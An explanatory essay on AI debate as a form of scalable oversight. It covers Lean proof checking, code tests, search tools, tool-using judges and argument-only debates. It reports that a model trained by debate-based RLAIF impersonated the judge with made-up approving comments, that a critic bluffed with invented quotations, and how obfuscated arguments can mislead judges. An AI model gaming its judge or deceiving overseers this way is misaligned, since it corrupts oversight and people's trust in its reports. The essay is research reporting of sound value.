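Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, the proof checker that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for their theorem. Lean addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. A judge who can't follow a single line of a proof can still run the checker on it, no matter who wrote it.

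In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth fluid that starts at rest to develop a singularity (a point where the flow stops being smooth) in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and verify it, and anyone can rerun the check. If two AI debaters disagreed about whether such a singularity is possible, the judge could settle it by running Lean on the proof.

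The judge would still need to know which theorem the code proves. The official problem offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one resolves it. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. If a debater cited this result to show that a fluid can break down without an outside force, the proof would be valid but would not establish that claim.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how small a mismatch between a theorem and its Lean version can be. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes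 a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof and the judge may not notice how little it proves.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by the post's count. In around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

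Even reading the formal statement can be hard work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. An opposing debater could help a lot by pointing to a wrong definition, because the judge would then have to compare only that definition with a textbook instead of reading thousands of lines.

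In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that there is a second mismatch, between OpenAI's Lean proof and the proof in its paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. If the Lean theorem is stated correctly, the mismatch doesn't affect whether it is true. But it matters to a judge who has to decide whether a debater's written explanation is sound, because a model that translates a flawed argument into Lean may quietly replace it with one that works.

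The checker needs some scrutiny too. Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof with the keyword "sorry" and add their own axioms, so the judge has to confirm that the code does neither. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can let a false proof through. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results verified in Lean, but writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". Relying on that authority is still a great improvement for the judge of an AI debate, because it isn't one of the debaters.

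### Test runs and calculations

Suppose a debater claims that a program always calculates delivery deadlines correctly. The opponent suggests testing it on an order placed on 31 December 2027 with 60 days to deliver. The correct deadline is 29 February 2028, because 2028 is a leap year. If the judge runs the program and it prints 1 March, the claim is false. If it prints 29 February, the judge learns only that the program is right in this case. A test run can therefore refute a general claim but can't prove it. This suits a debate because the opponent has an incentive to look for an input that fails.

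The judge also has to know the right output. If the contract counts the day of the order as the first day, the deadline is 28 February, and a correct program would fail the opponent's test.

A judge can check a calculation without knowing whether its inputs are correct. A penalty of $400 a day for three days' delay comes to $1,200, but the judge still needs evidence of the delay and has to read the contract to find out whether weekends count.

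### Judges who could not run the code

Experiments on debates about code often deliberately keep judges from running the code. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, judges with no programming experience heard arguments from models and then had to say which of two outputs a function would give. Running the function would have answered the question, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future in which models understand things that human experts don't. They dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers.

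Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested models as judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. A weaker judge, which sees the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone.

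The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The experimenters scored the judges using hidden tests for the programs and the correct grids for the puzzles. The judges couldn't run code, so when a critic offered a counterexample, they could only reason through what each line of the program would do with it.

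The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they take the precision *P* (the share of such verdicts that are right) and the recall *R* (the share of such solutions that the judge finds), and calculate

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, that judge is right 60.8% of the time, but its F1 is about 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.378.

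The scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The last column comes from the May paper and shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first under consultancy and then under full debate.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
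| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, and they rarely became more likely to reject correct ones.

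### A counterexample used and one ignored

In one contest problem, a program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or answer that no such tree exists. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n* or above a maximum. Without a critic, the Qwen judge went through the examples in the problem, added an easy case and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. (The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes contributes at least 1.) The judge rederived this minimum and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, an input neither debater had suggested. The program would build a tree with a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 instead of answering that no such tree exists, so the judge rejected the program.

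In another problem, the right answer for an input of 0 is 1, but the proposer's program prints 4. The critic raised this case, although it misstated the output as 0. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program has no such rule. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Running the program once with an input of 0 would have exposed the error.

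Judges can also find faults that don't exist. In a third case, the proposer's program was correct and the critic said so. The Qwen judge overruled them both on the grounds that one line would corrupt the data when a certain variable was −1, but the line before it prevents this.

### When a critique helped

The researchers conclude that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge verified the critic's objections instead of summarising them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Another model read the transcripts to estimate how often judges checked, and no human has validated its readings, but a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss for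 that reason.

The June update weakens the second condition. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and the researchers now suspect that judges were largely "rubber stamping" a better critic. Some of the drop must come from difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems, but judges that verify thoroughly should depend less on whether the critic is right. The critic and judge were always models from the same company, so they may also share blind spots.

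One critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with the critic's opening alone as with the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. With the Gemini models, one critique cost about $0.13 per puzzle, compared with $0.49 for a full debate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help in either of the two pairings tested, so the benefit seems to come from independent criticism and not just from more text.

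The advantage of debate over consultancy depends on the judge and its instructions. When the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, the advantage fell from 14.0 points (hundredths of macro-F1) to 7.3. With the original instructions and the larger Qwen model as judge, it was 3.3. Debate scores hardly changed in either case, and the gap narrowed because the judges did better without a critic. The update also added maths problems, where debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings, though in one of those two the judge did just as well when shown only the solution.

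A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 may favour debate because it rewards a judge for using both verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also raised ordinary accuracy, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings. The commenter also thought the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and both can win. The researchers accept that it is not adversarial. It does test scalable oversight, in that a weaker judge evaluates a stronger model's work, but it doesn't show what would happen if a debater tried to deceive the judge.

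### Debaters with search engines

Searching is the weakest of the four checks, but it covers the widest range of questions. In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave search tools to two debaters who had to decide whether a claim was true. The debaters and the judge all use the same underlying model, and the debaters are instructed to reach a consensus on an accurate answer, so this isn't a study of scalable oversight. Many studies with "debate" in their titles likewise use several models to raise accuracy, without requiring any of them to defend a falsehood before a weaker judge.

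One debater searches the live web and the other searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles. Each search returns three documents, and the debater says whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. After reading the other's answer, each debater can change its query and search again. If the two agree and their answers pass some automatic quality checks, the process stops. Otherwise, the judge decides after three rounds.

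The researchers used 200 claims from each of four collections. These are the average shares of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini:

| Debaters' tools | Correct |
|---|---|
| Neither has a tool | 51.8% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| One searches each | 71.0% |

Two different sources worked better than two copies of the same one, presumably because each contained some material the other lacked. Letting a single GPT-4o-mini search for documents lowered its accuracy from 47.0% to 44.0%, because it often retrieved irrelevant or incomplete material. The debate system beat an earlier one that retrieves all its documents before the debate starts, but only by 3.0 points. With 200 claims per collection, each score is uncertain by about six points either way, so that lead could be due to chance.

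Letting debaters revise their queries seems to have helped a little. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott's runs batted in, the first searches returned only season totals, but a later search for his career total returned the right figure, 1,860.

One of the automatic checks measures faithfulness. A model splits an answer into separate statements and calculates the share that the retrieved documents support. A high score means that an answer matches its source, as the quotation labels do in Khan and colleagues' debates, but the source may still be wrong or out of date. One claim about the police department in Fort Myers, Florida, had itself become outdated. The web search found that the police chief had recently died, so the claim was no longer true, but the answer key still listed it as true. A judge using search has to know which date the question is about, and the people who wrote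 this answer key needed to know it too.

### Judges with tools of their own

In *Tool-MAD* the judge reads what the debaters found but doesn't search. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, review systems in which the judge itself gathers evidence. They counted 60 uses of tools across 34 such judges, and running code and searching were the most common. The survey distinguishes four roles for a tool, which often overlap:

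- It can supply facts that the judge doesn't know, such as current medical guidance.
- It can make evidence easier to inspect, for example by searching a long log or enlarging part of an image.
- It can test a claim by running a program or a mathematical solver.
- It can let the judge interact with the thing it is judging, such as a piece of software, and decide from the record of what happened.

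The fourth role is closest to a court-ordered inspection of the buyer's gate. A judge who can open the folder can check whether an AI agent has saved a file, instead of relying on the agent's report that it did.

Some judges choose tools by fixed rules, such as running code for programming questions and searching for factual ones. Others search only when the evidence looks thin, let one result guide the next check, or design new tests. Fixed rules are easier to audit, but a judge whose checks are predictable may be easier to deceive, as in MixTalk.

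More checking doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The survey by You and colleagues compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But the benchmarks mostly measured preferences between answers, where outside evidence may matter less than in a factual dispute. The survey also warns that when later steps depend on earlier ones, an early mistake, such as extracting the wrong passage, affects everything after it. It classifies systems by how they check, not by whether the judge is weaker than the model it judges, so it is a better guide to what tools a debate judge could have than to how well debate with tools would work.

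### Faulty tests and exhausted budgets

The gpt-oss judge failed to use a good counterexample, but a judge can also use a check properly and get the wrong answer because the check is faulty. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported earlier experiments in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Half of the conditions used tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems with tests. Before running them, the researchers had found broken tests in 171 of the original problems and ambiguous instructions in 208. Fixing these faults raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points.

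They later reviewed the whole collection again, mostly with models, and flagged at least one fault in 646 problems (57%). In one problem, a test required a program to produce three files with the same name in the same place, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names. The judge rightly approved both programs, but the test failed them.

Debate can make such faults worse. A critic who notices a bad test can truthfully predict that a good program will fail it, and the critic is rewarded if the test result is used to judge who was right. But debates are also good at exposing these faults, because two capable models who disagree about a simple program have often read an ambiguous instruction in different ways. The researchers used debate transcripts to find the problems, and their review independently found nine of ten faults that BigCodeBench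 users had already reported.

A sound check can still require more computing resources than the judge has. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The Xena post recounts that Anthropic asked its writer to look at the proof, but the writer's computer quickly ran out of memory. The writer told Anthropic that they could make no claims about the proof until they had seen the code compile, which it did only after Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

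The author treated an unfinished check as no result, and the judge of an AI debate should do the same. A true claim could lose just because its proof takes too much time or memory to verify if the judge counted the unfinished check against it, while accepting the proof anyway could let a debater win by submitting one too large to check. But most debate designs make the judge pick a winner, so a judge who runs out of time or memory has to decide from the arguments. The judge should also be wary of running checks on a debater's computer, because the debater could control the results.

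## Debates that rest on argument alone

In many debate designs, the judge receives only the debaters' speeches and at most the question, with no source text, program to run or search engine. Every claim about the world has to come from one of the debaters or from the judge's own memory.

### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, compares debates that rest on argument alone with debates about a text hidden from the judge. It uses 128 questions from each of nine sets, each question with two possible answers. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and a tool verified the passages they quoted. Five sets, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, had no article. The ninth had questions with images, which the judge could also see.

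Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models took turns as judge. This is how each judge did after a debate, compared with answering alone:

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference. The two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and on closed questions Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself that had no information it lacked. For the two judges in the middle rows, argument alone brought a small gain or none.

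The researchers also let a model choose which answer to defend. With a lone consultant, judges believed wrong choices about as readily as right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. On closed questions, these effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate with an opponent than with a lone consultant.

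### Missing information as a rival explanation

Perhaps debate helps on hidden-text tasks only because the debaters give the judge facts it lacked. Most of the 2024 results fit this explanation. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so debate gave the judge only part of what the article would have. On tasks with no hidden text, most of the gain disappeared. More persuasive debaters also raised accuracy on the hidden-text tasks but made little difference on closed questions.

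Quotations can't be the whole explanation, because a consultant supplies them too, and debate still beat consultancy on the hidden-text tasks. Hearing from both sides must have added something. Debate also beat consultancy on closed questions, but this is weaker evidence that hearing both sides helps. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a consultant doing so on a closed question has no new facts to offer and can only mislead.

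The hidden-text tasks also differ from the closed ones in two ways, since the debaters supply facts the judge lacks and a tool verifies them. Khan and colleagues came closer to separating these differences when they removed the quotations from their debates, and their judge then did worse than in any other version. The judge seems to benefit from new facts as long as it has some reason to trust them.

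### Training on solutions the judge can read

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, but the 2024 experiment used models that were already trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested debate during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

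Alice writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and Bob writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers trained a single model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both roles, and kept the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge.

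Under the judge's instructions, nobody has a calculator, a search engine or a way to run code. Alice may use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree. But the judge must reject a solution that relies on an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution without proving it in full, because Alice might have made it up. A court would ask for evidence that a document is genuine, whereas this judge refuses to rely on outside documents. Apart from the standard facts, the judge is left with only reasoning that a patient reader could in principle work through.

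On problems outside the training set, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. A model rewarded from the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. More importantly, accuracy held up for much longer after the peak with Bob than without him, when it fell as training went on even though the judge's votes became more favourable.

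The reason seems to be that the judge stayed useful. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the answer key. Let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

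On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge approves 65 of those along with 20 of the 30 incorrect ones. The judge is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.34 because it approves most of the incorrect answers. During training, the judge's MCC declined steadily without Bob and stayed level for much longer with him.

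One problem shows how the judge went wrong without Bob. During the day a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, letter 8 is done. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice reasoned that any selection of letters 1 to 7 could be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would always come first. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive partway through the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the total over all selections is 704.

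The judge could have found this mistake by thinking, but it repeated Alice's reasoning and approved the answer. Alice's solution also contained made-up approving comments from the judge and from Bob, who wasn't taking part. By the time training was 30% complete, such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

These tricks did not become dominant when Bob was present. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression by using a value that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, Bob made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the solution and rejected the objection.

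### When the critic deceives the judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Bob came to rely on bluffs, routinely inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. The solution was in the judge's transcript, so a text search like the one in Khan and colleagues' debates would have exposed every invented quotation. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply.

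The normal judge also needed protection, because in early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think a model trained by debate will probably learn to exploit its judge unless the rules restrict the players. Their word limits prevented this, but they leave an honest critic little room to explain a subtle error.

In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So a debater may be able to recognise the truth without being able to show it to the judge, even in mathematics.

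### Factual disputes without sources

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) uses questions that nobody can settle by algebra, about ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. The human judges were told not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other source.

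One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater argued that the government had banned them, restricting an existing market, and cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other argued that the government had funded research and then given up because nobody had built a supersonic aircraft reliable enough for commercial use. Nothing in the transcript could show a judge which debater was making things up, though a judge who already knew about Concorde would have had a good idea.

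Of the 92 people who judged a debate without any outside check, 41.3% chose the right statement beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The judges were still right only 57.6% of the time. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so that isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The majority verdict of three judges who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Discussion didn't improve accuracy. In the groups that talked, it was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

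Model judges can check claims independently against facts from their training. In some versions the researchers removed this check by giving the judge a true or false belief about the topic and telling it not to rely on general knowledge. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may have given these judges conflicting guidance, because they also let a judge change its mind for sufficiently strong reasons.

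People gained more than models, and the researchers suggest this is because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The same explanation applies to the hidden-text tasks, except that here nobody verified the information. The judges had to guess which debater's facts were real, and they guessed somewhat better than before.

### A judge who accepts what the models agree on

In a July 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues argue that weak judges shouldn't have to decide between two sophisticated arguments. In their alternative, disagreement resolution, two expert models each answer a hard question and then look for the exact point on which they differ. They have up to five rounds, and in each round either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then gives the final answer.

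The judge sees the question, the answer options, and the two models' answers and reasoning. It has no tools or source texts, and its instructions tell it to rely on logical coherence instead of its knowledge of the subject. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and one of them was right. These are the average scores for two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

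| What the judge received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Two independent answers with reasons | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did worse here than two experts who never responded to each other. The last row is weak evidence about judging, though, because the two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it was passing on the models' conclusion whether or not it could follow their reasoning.

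The discussion itself was often useful. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model's first answer was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still scored between 60% and 77% on two of the three question sets. On the hardest set it scored between 34% and 52%, because the models often agreed on a wrong answer.

Courts, too, generally accept facts that both sides agree on. This is reasonable because a party rarely concedes a damaging fact unless it is true. Two cooperating models don't have opposed interests, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would be a problem for either method.

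### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A judge who understands every step of an argument may still be unable to trust it if there are too many steps. Barnes and Christiano encountered this difficulty in their debates about physics puzzles, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. A few of its steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

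A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that it has no prime factors smaller than itself, picks a number *X*, and claims that there are none below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could use the same skill to factor the number. Bob won the prime-counting game in the 2018 proposal because he could count the primes in each half, whereas the honest debater here can't tell which range contains a factor.

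The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that the proof behind the quick test must contain an error. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that verifying the test is much easier than finding the factors. For the physics questions, however, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

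Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and either all of them are right or exactly one is wrong. The judge thinks the two possibilities equally likely and checks 20 steps at random. If there is a bad step, the judge will miss it 98% of the time. After finding 20 good steps, the judge should put the probability of a flaw at

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.5%.

The checking has told the judge almost nothing.

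Barnes and Christiano describe how to make such arguments. The debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten independent claims like this, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. At least one premise is therefore almost certainly false, and the debater doesn't need to know which one.

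Honest arguments can look much the same. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written around 30 claims and completed less than half of the argument. Their largest disagreement over any of the final claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident in such claims to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano consider it unreasonable to expect that.

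An expert may also know the answer from intuition built up over many cases. To convince a layperson, the expert has to make a different and much longer argument, and may be no better than anyone else at finding mistakes in it.

The problem also undermines the theory that debate could settle questions in PSPACE or even NEXP, because those results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. These are the questions a judge could settle by checking a single written proof in polynomial time, with the help of random choices. A debate can still handle arguments too long for a person to read, as long as the debaters can search them for mistakes.

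An exhibit could end some of these debates immediately. Two smaller numbers whose product is RSA-2048 would refute the claim that it has no factors, and the judge could check them with one multiplication, although neither debater can find them. Somebody could test the puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it by putting a block of ice in a tub and watching the water level, but a judge who receives only speeches can't run that test.

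### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered the problem in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator states how probable each smaller claim is.
3. The prover picks one of the estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
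4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents an argument with 1,000 essential steps. The estimator can't locate the mistake, so it gives every step a probability of 99.5%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%, and the conclusion fails. To win, the prover has to name a step where the estimate is wrong, but it can't locate the mistake either, so it has lost its advantage.

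Now suppose all 1,000 steps are correct. The estimator can give the same figures, and the honest prover then has to persuade a person that some step deserves 100% instead of 99.5%. Hardly anyone can judge so small a difference. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption, that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the estimates. A conclusion resting on 40 overlapping studies can meet this condition, because lowering each probability by half a percentage point barely affects it. A chain of 1,000 essential deductions doesn't meet it, and Li and colleagues' ban on fragile arguments also excludes such chains.

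If a true claim has no stable argument, the honest prover may not be able to establish it. A dishonest prover gains nothing from this, so the protocol becomes less useful but no less safe. The theory leaves open the empirical question of how many important claims have stable arguments.

The protocol also doesn't provide the facts. In a dispute about the truck, the prover and the estimator would give the judge only two different probabilities.

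### Where argument can be enough

The case for relying on argument alone is strongest when each step is short and the judge can redo it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the players must combine 3, 3, 7 and 7 to make 24, using each number exactly once. The question asks which intermediate result is correct. Without help, the judge chose 6. In the debate, one model defended 6 for five rounds and never produced a working expression. Its best attempt, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the sevens. The other model defended 3/7 and wrote

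(3 + 3/7) × 7 = 21 + 3 = 24.

The judge chose 3/7, and anyone can check the line. Being able to check the reasoning probably also helped the listeners in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, where experts exchanged reasons, and the better judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, who worked through critiques.

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Because a flawed argument can still end in the right number, a judge who found a bad step might have to solve the whole problem, which takes away part of the benefit of having a critic.

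Argument alone can settle a factual dispute only where the judge already knows something that helps decide it. A defender of argument could say that many factual disputes also meet this condition. The debates about supersonic flight support this to a degree, since people with some background knowledge could use it to choose between two stories. But a judge from outside the warehouse has no such knowledge of whether a truck came on 27 February.

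Judgements of quality are difficult in another way, because there may be no single fact to look up. Suppose two models debate which of two research proposals is better. One model might point out that the rival proposal's main experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, which the judge could confirm by reasoning alone. It might also claim that somebody has already tried the idea, which a judge with a search engine could check.

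It is harder to settle by argument whether the idea deserves a year's work. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be much harder for a model judge to recognise on questions like this than in mathematics. Exhibits would also help less, because the most useful one would be the research result, which doesn't exist when someone has to decide whether to do the research.
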